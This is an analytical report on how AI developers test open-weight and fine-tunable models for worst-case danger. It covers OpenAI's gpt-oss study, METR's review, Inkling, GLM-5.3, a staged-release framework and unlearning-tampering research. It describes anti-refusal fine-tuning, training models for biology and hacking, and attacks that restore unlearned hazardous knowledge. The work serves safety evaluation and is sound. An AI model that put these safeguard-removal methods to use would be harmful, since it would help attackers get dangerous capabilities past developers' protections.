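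Version 3.4 also describes a much richer adversary than the moderately resourced group in version 2.2. Its threshold for new weapons considers a well-resourced team, which might have millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. Such a team could easily pay to fine-tune a model if it had the weights. Anthropic asks what the team could accomplish "using the model", but doesn't say whether that includes fine-tuning it first.

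### The documents side by side

In the table, "commitment" means the company wrote that it would do something, and "practice" means it described something as its aim or usual way of working. "Silent" means the main text doesn't address the point.

| Document | Testing a version that doesn't refuse | Training it for the dangerous task | Attacker whose resources the test should match | New assessment when the company offers fine-tuning |
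|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta, 2023 | Commitment | Commitment, for each kind of misuse | Silent, beyond "worst known case" | Silent |
| OpenAI, version 2, 2025 | Practice | Practice, if attackers' access calls for it | Practice: the attacker in OpenAI's threat model, with no budget given | Commitment, if the old reports no longer apply |
| OpenAI, governance framework, 2026 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent on customers' fine-tuning |
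| Anthropic, version 2.2, 2025 | Commitment | Commitment to consider the gain | Commitment: a realistic attacker, with no budget given | Silent, but practice of leaving headroom |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 2026 | Silent | Silent | Silent on tests, though one threshold describes a team with millions of dollars | Silent |

OpenAI made the only unconditional promise to train models for dangerous tasks in its 2023 document, which it has since replaced. For a company that wants to sell customization, the most useful rule still in force is in version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which treats the start of fine-tuning as a possible reason to reassess a model. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, so it may have little further use for this rule.

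A company may do more or less than its framework requires. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It believed there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models. It also admitted that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the safety buffer the policy then called for, and that its methods could not confidently predict such buffers.

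Those missing techniques cost little and need no training. If evaluators sometimes skipped them, an outsider shouldn't assume that they did expensive capability training that the rule only asked them to consider. OpenAI did do this training for gpt-oss, but that was an open-weight release, the only situation in which version 2 expressly mentions fine-tuning the test model.

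## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger one has about 117 billion parameters but runs on a single high-end graphics chip, so people can use it without a data centre. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, then tested it. In the earlier notation, they were estimating C*(M, B).

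### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who knows machine learning, has strong infrastructure for RL, can collect expert data in a dangerous field, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing time. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can give gpt-oss substantial further training. To play the attacker, the team used OpenAI's most effective RL methods and the training software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Few real attackers could match these tools.

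An attacker with a budget near the top of the assumed seven-figure range could pay for as many computing hours as OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million. The attacker would still lack the data, the know-how and the money for failed runs, so the main difference between him and a developer is expertise.

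Wallace and colleagues don't report what their own training runs cost. OpenAI marked cost estimates for follow-up when it answered its outside reviewers. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the results apply to an attacker with $1 million or one with $9 million.

### Biology

The team first put the model through an extra round of RL that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The team then trained the model further on biology tasks, letting it use a web browser as it worked.

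A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues used four sets of questions as a stand-in for studying novices. The first is a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down. The second has long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench sets the same task with procedures that scientists wrote up from their own work and that are not online.

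The table gives the scores, in percent, that Wallace and colleagues plotted. They tested o3, which was OpenAI's strongest closed reasoning model at the time, with a browser and without refusals. The three rival open-weight models had no browser and no extra training.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
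| With anti-refusal training | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| With anti-refusal training and browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| With anti-refusal training, browsing and biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

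Subtracting each gpt-oss row from the next gives the points each step added.

| Step | Tacit knowledge | Long-form threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-refusal training | −1.0 | +62.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |
| Browsing | +8.4 | +4.4 | +3.1 | +0.9 |
| Biology training | +0.3 | +4.6 | +2.6 | +1.1 |

Anti-refusal training made a very large difference on the long-form questions, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. It made little difference on the other tests, whose questions are mostly harmless on their own.

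Browsing helped most with tacit knowledge, where an answer may depend on finding a particular paper or its authors. The biology training, the only step that is strictly capability training, added 0.3 to 4.6 points. Some of the tests have confidence intervals several points wide, so part of the gain may be noise. An evaluator who skipped this training and tested a helpful-only model with a browser would have come within five points of the final score on every test, but OpenAI could not have known this without doing the training.

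OpenAI had put gpt-oss through extensive RL on a wide range of tasks before release, and Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic change from adding more. A model that had received less RL might improve more, so the small gain doesn't show that capability training is generally weak.

OpenAI and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also ran four outside tests. On the three with an o3 score, the fully trained gpt-oss averaged 50.1%, o3 averaged 50.4%, and Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, averaged 46.0%. On the fourth, a virology test, gpt-oss scored 42.2% after anti-refusal training, 38.2% with browsing, and 36.4% after the biology training. The test had only 101 questions, so the fall could be chance. Either way, the best estimate of C*(M, B) for virology is 42.2%, the score of the version with the least training.

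Wallace and colleagues also checked whether OpenAI's pre-training choices had reduced gpt-oss's biology knowledge. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. For comparison, the team removed the refusals of o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two models scored about the same.

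The team took this as a hint that an attacker could not gain much quickly by adding biology data back. This inference is weak because halving a dataset leaves half of it in place. An attacker might learn more from documents that the filter removed completely, a possibility that Wallace and colleagues say they did not test.

### Cybersecurity

For hacking, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are contest puzzles where the solver breaks into a program or cracks a code to find a hidden piece of text. The model worked in a terminal with common hacking tools and could browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions. The training challenges were high-school, college-level or unsorted, and the team kept the professional ones for the final test.

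The trained model did slightly better than the original on professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. With 12 attempts allowed at each challenge, it scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's model card.

The team also used five simulated computer networks, where the model had to plan an attack and carry out several steps in a row. Without hints, every model scored 0%. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success with hints, but OpenAI writes in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with hints. The team had tested a version from shortly before the release, which may explain the difference.

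Most of what had raised the biology scores didn't help here. There were no refusals to remove, and even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases. Browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The model failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools, or giving up on promising ideas too early. Practice on a few hundred puzzles did little to fix these habits.

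The team also tried other methods, including supervised fine-tuning on another model's successful solutions and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, but none added more than four points.

An attacker can also simply keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far this would get him with the formula

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)),

where k is the number of attempts, p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how much each new attempt adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is smaller, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so extra attempts are worth less. As an invented example, take a model that solves half of the challenges within 12 attempts. With α at 1 it would need 24 attempts to solve three-quarters of them, and with α at 0.5 it would need 48.

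The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They note that a rich attacker could afford this when searching public source code for flaws on their own machines. An attacker trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network could not make hundreds of failed attempts.

### The category OpenAI left out

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers AI self-improvement. A model is High in this category if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI ran self-improvement tests on gpt-oss as released and after anti-refusal training, but it did not train the model to do better on them.

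Wallace and colleagues say they left out this fine-tuning partly because the model was not close to High. They also thought incremental fine-tuning was unlikely to raise these abilities much, since gpt-oss had already trained on many software and research problems. The first reason is not enough by itself, because the team did fine-tune for cybersecurity, where by its own account existing frontier models were also "solidly below" High. The decision therefore depends on the prediction about fine-tuning, which nobody tested.

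The cybersecurity results give the prediction some indirect support, because training on hacking challenges did little to improve time management, tool use or persistence, which research engineering also requires. However, Cosine had reported a large gain in programming from fine-tuning GPT-4o, though that model had not had the same kind of RL.

The risk of a mistake was probably small in August 2025, because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini still scored higher than gpt-oss on self-improvement tests and neither was rated High. This reasoning applies only to gpt-oss at that time, and a developer with a stronger model would need to run the experiment.

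### Two questions before release

OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, which is a question about the absolute level of danger. It also asked about marginal risk, meaning whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both questions and released the model.

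OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the tuned model did not reach High. Much of the argument relies on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a tuned gpt-oss that does no better than o3 should be below High too. The two models scored nearly the same on tacit knowledge, though the paper's text puts gpt-oss one point ahead, while the plotted scores and the model card put o3 ahead. o3 was clearly better on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench.

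The biology result depends heavily on those two tests. The fully trained gpt-oss far exceeded the experts on the long-form questions. On tacit knowledge, it scored below the 80% that experts reached as a group but above the 63% that marks a strong individual expert. It fell well short only in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, scoring 28.2% on ProtocolQA compared with 42% for the median expert.

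OpenAI notes in the model card that the hacking scores are probably lower bounds, and Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the worst case in biology too. Their training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and they did no further pre-training. On ProtocolQA, a biology test, the model scored 26 points below the experts' 54%, so a better training method could still raise its score. It is harder to say how close the model came to High overall, because OpenAI didn't publish the threshold for that level.

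To assess marginal risk, the team compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with rival models that had not been fine-tuned. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than a fair comparison would, since an attacker could also fine-tune DeepSeek or Qwen. Even so, at least one rival came close to gpt-oss or beat it on tacit knowledge and the long-form questions. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier.

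TroubleshootingBench is the exception. The tuned gpt-oss scored 25.7%, compared with 18.4% for the best of the three rival open models, and even the released version beat all three by a statistically significant margin. So gpt-oss had its clearest lead over other open models in laboratory troubleshooting, and weakness in that skill was keeping these models below High. OpenAI's answer is fair for most of the tests, but an assessor who cares mainly about that skill would give this test more weight.

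The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss also depended on other companies' models. When the work began, OpenAI's main comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the tuned gpt-oss generally performed better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the tests, and OpenAI judged them competitive with the tuned gpt-oss, so the marginal risk fell even though gpt-oss had not changed. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of developers could each release a model only slightly better than the last and together take open-weight models past the High threshold. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

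Both answers hold only for the summer of 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that by December, OpenAI was warning that its coming models would probably be High for cybersecurity. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, later found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on a set of hacking tasks as the best models released four months before it. In biology, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, a score of about 54% on the virology test, though gpt-oss took a version that had only the questions without images. A developer repeating the study now would need to compare its model with newer rivals and could not use o3 to represent the frontier.

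### METR's review

Before it ran the final experiments, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR published its own account in October (METR, 2025). The reviewers read an early draft, a description of the training data, and results from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, and they met OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

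METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to get OpenAI's approval for its post. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a comparison between the published paper and the earlier draft.

METR made 17 recommendations, marked six as urgent, and counts five of those six as implemented. For example, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, added training data closer to that test, and reported results that distinguish refusals from lack of skill. OpenAI reported some of the most useful numbers in the study, including the separate scores after anti-refusal training, at METR's request.

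METR says OpenAI reported adopting 9 of the 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to 8. The most likely explanation is that they classify the sixth urgent recommendation, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, differently. OpenAI lists it as done, while METR calls it partly addressed and doesn't count it, though neither confirms that this explains the difference. METR may instead have taken its 9 from the model card, where OpenAI gives no separate count for METR but reports adopting 11 of 22 recommendations from all reviewers, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones.

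METR's complaint about the criteria matters more than the count. METR asked, for instance, which expert scores a model would have to beat to be rated High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them.

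OpenAI published the experts' scores and describes some of them as indicative thresholds, but an outsider can't work out how they combine. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests and missed it only on ProtocolQA. If a model has to beat all four, o3 was one test away from High, but if three were enough, o3 would already have been there, and gpt-oss might have been too. One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds as an imperfect measure of real laboratory work. OpenAI refused because this would have left a major gap in its evidence.

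METR also describes a case that the threat model left out. A biology start-up might do major retraining of gpt-oss for its own business and then release the new weights. Wallace and colleagues considered only what one attacker could do within his own budget. An attacker who downloads the start-up's model gets that retraining for free and can spend his whole budget on training the model further.

If the start-up's version is M′, the risk is C*(M′, B), which can be higher than the C*(M, B) that OpenAI set out to estimate. This matters particularly in biology, because the High threshold there concerns novices, who could hardly carry out the training that Wallace and colleagues did. A novice is much more likely to download a model that somebody else has tuned, as people can already do with "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models.

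## Inkling and the open-weight framework of Concordia AI and Z.AI

Thinking Machines wants customers like the biology start-up in METR's example, which retrains an open model for its own business. The company sells fine-tuning through a service called Tinker. On July 15, 2026, it released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, for other developers to build on and customize. They can tune it on Tinker or download the weights and train it themselves. A smaller version, Inkling-Small, followed on July 30.

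### What Thinking Machines tested

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of testing. The company's own evaluations covered weapons and hacking, ordinary misuse, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous skills in weapons and hacking, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for breaches of the company's policies, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its weapons and hacking tests on them.

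Since neither model was among the strongest available, the company mainly assessed marginal risk. It concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. The general scores in Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) fit this conclusion. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Inkling scored 63.8% and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%.

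Thinking Machines says that finding a model does not advance the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its customizability or its accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use. On accessibility, it answered that people could already download models at least as strong as Inkling, which is close to the argument it had called insufficient.

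Two equally strong models can differ a lot in how many people can run them. The compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 GB of graphics memory. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), the smaller model needs 180 GB, which fits on a single high-end chip, and did slightly better than Inkling on a test of fixing software.

The fine-tuning study is the only experiment on customization that the company describes. Because the model is sold as a base for fine-tuning, its risk assessment depends heavily on what that study covered.

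### A worst-case study with no reported capability training

Thinking Machines wrote in the Inkling card that it had tested "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. In the later post, it called this a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities and credited OpenAI with the framework for fine-tuning safety. The variants it describes are helpful-only models, though the study sounds like the test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Neither the post nor the two model cards report any training to make Inkling better at biology or hacking.

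The company gives no scores for the helpful-only models either. It reports only that they gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It doesn't name those existing models or say whether it had removed their refusals too.

All the safety scores in the cards are for the models as released. Inkling, for example, scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, where a high score in this card means that the model withheld harmful help. Thinking Machines writes that refusals can't count as a durable safeguard once the weights are public, but it published no figures for what the model can do after someone removes them.

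In the earlier notation, Thinking Machines measured a lower bound on C*(M, B) but did not publish the number. The bound may be close to the true value, since capability training added little to gpt-oss. But another company's model improved much more in 2026.

The Chinese developer Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, a month after Inkling. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.AI kept GLM-5.2's base model and used more tasks and computing power in post-training. The company let the model practise hacking in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Z.AI's own score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

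Outside testing supports the starting figure. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the same test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic got complete exploits from GLM-5.3 in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 from its own Claude Mythos Preview. So the gain is probably real, but Anthropic counted only complete exploits, which means its figures can't be compared directly with Z.AI's percentages.

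GLM-5.2 was already an open-weight model. An assessor who tested it as released would have recorded about 24%, but more training on the same base raised that figure above 50%. Few attackers have Z.AI's staff, data and computing power, and the company may have started from a version it never published. Even so, post-training alone produced a large gain, which a helpful-only test of GLM-5.2 would have missed.

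### Other open-weight releases

Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was, to their knowledge, the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests. They checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5. They cautioned that a developer may run a test without mentioning it. Inkling came out after this survey, so their statement is out of date if removing refusals counts as adversarial fine-tuning and Inkling is strong enough to be a frontier model.

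Less is documented about three other open-weight models released in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became available on July 16, with its weights due by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI tested its hacking skills between those dates and describe no fine-tuning. Kimi K3 was already willing to develop exploits, so anti-refusal training would have added little, though capability training might have added much more. Moonshot may have done its own tests, but NVIDIA's card for the model lists the testing details as "Undisclosed".

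Meta released Muse Glimmer on August 10, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). It has 30 billion parameters and runs on a good home computer. In the model card, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces, Meta rates the model's risk as moderate or lower. Meta ran biology and chemistry tests, but it inferred the rating for hacking and loss of control from Muse Spark, a stronger model with the same rating. Meta mentions no adversarial fine-tuning in the card, although it offers the full weights "for fine-tuning and research".

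Meta's inference is reasonable for the model as released. A small model's maximum capability is probably lower after fine-tuning too, but this isn't guaranteed, as the example of the invented models A and B showed at the start. Muse Glimmer is also far cheaper to fine-tune than a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so more people can try to do it.

Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Press accounts of those two weeks don't mention anyone fine-tuning the model. Kumari reports that after the release, Anthropic weakened the model's refusals and found that it still performed most normal tasks.

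The table shows which modified versions each developer is known to have tested before release. "None known" doesn't rule out an unpublished test.

| Release | Version without refusals | Version with capability training | Scores for modified versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Yes | Yes, in biology and hacking | Published |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small, July 2026 | Yes | None reported | Not published |
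| Kimi K3, July 2026 | None known | None known | None known |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | None known | None known | None known |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | None known | None known | None known |

### The framework's rule and its three zones

Z.AI also developed, with Concordia AI, the framework that most clearly calls for these tests. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the same position because people can tamper with these models after release.

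Under the framework, assessors judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could turn it into (C*) and a closed model as deployed (C). Tse and colleagues add that an open model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower released score than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody controls where it runs.

They don't say how much lower. Like Anthropic's headroom, a fixed reduction could not stop model A without also stopping the safer model B. A developer who has measured the tuned scores can tell the models apart, but might still want some margin because so many people will have access.

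Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones, which determine how the developer may release them.

- **Green:** The developer may publish the weights. The remaining risk must be broadly acceptable for the original model and for versions that other people make from it, including maliciously fine-tuned ones.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with precautions, so the developer releases the model gradually or to a limited group. It might admit vetted researchers first, or offer the model through its own service while it decides about the weights.
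- **Red:** The model has crossed a line that the framework treats as unacceptable, such as a specified level of danger in biology or hacking. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

A developer can't put a model in the green zone based only on how it behaves as released. The yellow zone is harder to apply to open models than to closed ones. The provider of a closed model can keep it in the yellow zone for years by checking customers and filtering answers, but a developer loses those controls once the weights are public. In practice, the developer of an open-weight model in the yellow zone has to delay release until it has reason to believe that the risk has fallen.

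Tse and colleagues say that if a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, the response must come from the wider group of people and companies around it.

### GLM-5.3 as the framework's example

Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 to illustrate staged release. In their account, vetted security partners evaluated the model first, broader access followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, whom the framework thanks for feedback, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

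The evidence for this example is weak. Z.AI helped write the framework, and the only source cited for the release is Z.AI's own statement of August 14, about two weeks before the weights came out. That statement shows what the company planned, but not whether it finished the evaluations or what they found. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* later confirmed that the weights were out, but its account of the intervening period also came from the company.

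Accounts also differ on who got access first. My Big Plunge reports that the model was available through Z.AI's coding products and API from August 14, whereas Tse and colleagues say security partners got it first. eWeek offers a possible explanation, that Z.AI restricted only the sensitive exploit features to vetted partners. If so, Z.AI staged access to those features more than access to the model itself.

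Z.AI could have added a stage in which outsiders fine-tuned the model on Z.AI's machines. Casper and colleagues mention hosted fine-tuning as a possible step before full release, and note that a developer doing this would usually leave the training data unrestricted to see what realistic misuse looks like. Such a trial would have given Z.AI some evidence about C*(M, B) while it could still withhold the weights. The framework's account of the release doesn't include such a stage or specify which zone GLM-5.3 was in when Z.AI released the weights.

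### Closed models that customers can train

The rule for closed models lets the provider count system prompts (standing instructions), refusal training and monitoring as safeguards. If the provider sells fine-tuning, a customer can usually write their own system prompt and can train the refusals away. The remaining safeguards are monitoring and any filters the provider runs outside the model.

A risk assessment should give only partial credit for screening customers' training data, because a customer who wants a dangerous model has a reason to disguise the examples. Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised data as an open technical problem.

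So the closed-model half of the rule works for a model that nobody outside the company can train, as long as the weights aren't stolen. It fails for hosted fine-tuning if "as deployed" means the model before customers change it. It could work if the provider counts the training service as part of the deployment and assesses the fine-tuned models with its monitoring active.

Thinking Machines says hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than a service that only answers questions, but less than open weights, because the provider can monitor customers and end their access. This is probably right for attackers with plenty of money and skill, but an attacker with little of either may find a hosted service more useful than the weights of a very large model. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest open models to lie mainly with well-resourced actors, since running and training these models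 takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Inkling at full precision needs a cluster with 2 TB of GPU memory just to run, and a fine-tuning service supplies both the cluster and the software.

Tinker's controls do little to limit misuse of Inkling, because customers who lose their accounts can download the weights and rent machines elsewhere. Such controls would matter much more for a closed model. Its provider could measure the risk by fine-tuning the model as a customer would, through the same service and with the same checks, and then scoring the result. Tse and colleagues already ask developers of open models to test again whenever the "release mode" changes, and starting to sell fine-tuning of a closed model also changes its release mode.

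## Measuring how much fine-tuning a dangerous capability takes

A provider that fine-tunes its own model as a customer would, and then scores it, learns only what that training run achieved. More data, a different method or a luckier run might have achieved more. Researchers measure how much protection a safeguard gives by training the model further to undo it and recording how much work it takes to bring the dangerous capability back. They have done this mostly on small open-weight models, which are practical to retrain dozens of times.

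### Effort, curve and gap

In the notation introduced at the start, C*(M, B) is the highest score anyone can get from model M with budget B. To express tamper resistance as a number, fix the score and ask for the budget instead. If T is the threshold, then

E*(M, T) = the smallest budget B for which C*(M, B) is at least T.

As with C*, experiments can only give bounds. A team that reaches the threshold for $50 has shown that E* is at most $50. If a team spends $50 without reaching the threshold, it has shown only that its own method costs more than that, and E* could still be $5.

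Researchers measure fine-tuning effort in training steps, examples, tokens or dollars. A step is one update to the weights and can use a few examples or thousands, so step counts are hard to compare. One study below ran 5,000 steps on 1.3 billion tokens, while another ran about 10,000 steps on 305 million, which is about twice the steps on less than a quarter of the data. Tokens are easier to compare, but training on each token takes more compute in a larger model. Dollar figures account for model size, but they change with chip prices and usually leave out the cost of data, expertise and failed runs.

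A single measurement can mislead, whatever the unit. The table below gives invented scores for two models on a dangerous task after different amounts of fine-tuning. The threshold is 60.

| Spent on tuning | Model X | Model Y | Model Y without its safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | 65 |
| $10 | 45 | 21 | 67 |
| $100 | 50 | 24 | 70 |
| $1,000 | 52 | 66 | 74 |
| $10,000 | 53 | 77 | 77 |

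An assessor needs the whole curve of a model's score against fine-tuning effort, because testing at a single budget can mislead. An assessor who tests only at $100 will worry about model X, which scores 50, and approve model Y, which scores 24. But X has almost stopped improving, while Y crosses the threshold somewhere between $100 and $1,000. Testing only at $10,000 would identify Y as the dangerous model but wouldn't show how little an attacker has to spend to reach the threshold.

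The last column also lets an assessor measure the gap between the safeguarded model and a stripped version after the same training. For model Y, the gap is 45 points at release, 46 at $100, 8 at $1,000 and zero at $10,000. Y therefore already had the skill at release, and its safeguard raised the price of reaching a score of 60 from nothing to several hundred dollars at most. Without the stripped version, an assessor couldn't tell whether a low score was due to a working safeguard or a lack of skill.

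### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is further training meant to remove something a model has learned. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model made by Meta. They saved the model at eight stages of each method and added one that other researchers had published, which gave them 65 models to attack.

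They measured the hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on biology that experts chose as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. To compare the methods, they used a formula that also counts damage to the model's general ability:

unlearning score = (fall in hazardous score − fall in general score) / (original hazardous score − score from guessing).

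A perfect method scores 1. The best method, representation rerouting, scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. It cut the WMDP-Bio score from 70% to 26% and general ability by about one point, so it scores (44 − 1) / (70 − 25), or 0.96.

The team then tried 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model itself by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or altering its internal activations as it ran. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores in percent for the best version from each method. The last column gives scores on a test of conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1, where random output scores 0.1.

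| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 |
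| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.78 |

With representation rerouting, tampering raised the score by 40 points, while the best prompt raised it by two. A tester who only wrote prompts would therefore have judged the method almost perfect.

The knowledge also came back quickly. None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and one raised the score by over 25 points in a single step against six of the eight methods. That is too little material to teach the answers to an exam of more than a thousand questions, so the models must have kept most of the knowledge.

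TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, was the exception. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the model's score by more than ten points. But the TAR models could barely hold a conversation, so few people would want to use or attack them.

Che and colleagues also found that fine-tuning tests can be useful for closed models, because they give a cautious estimate of what clever users will later get by prompting. On 64 of the 65 models tested, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. When the British government's AI institute supplied private prompt attacks that most of the team had never seen, fine-tuning still matched or beat them on 60 models. All 65 models came from the same Llama model, though, and others may behave differently.

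### Leaving the knowledge out

Knowledge that a model never learned should be harder to restore, because the attacker has to teach it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without hazardous biology. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a long list. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the team found no loss in unrelated abilities.

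A model can score 46% on the original WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version.

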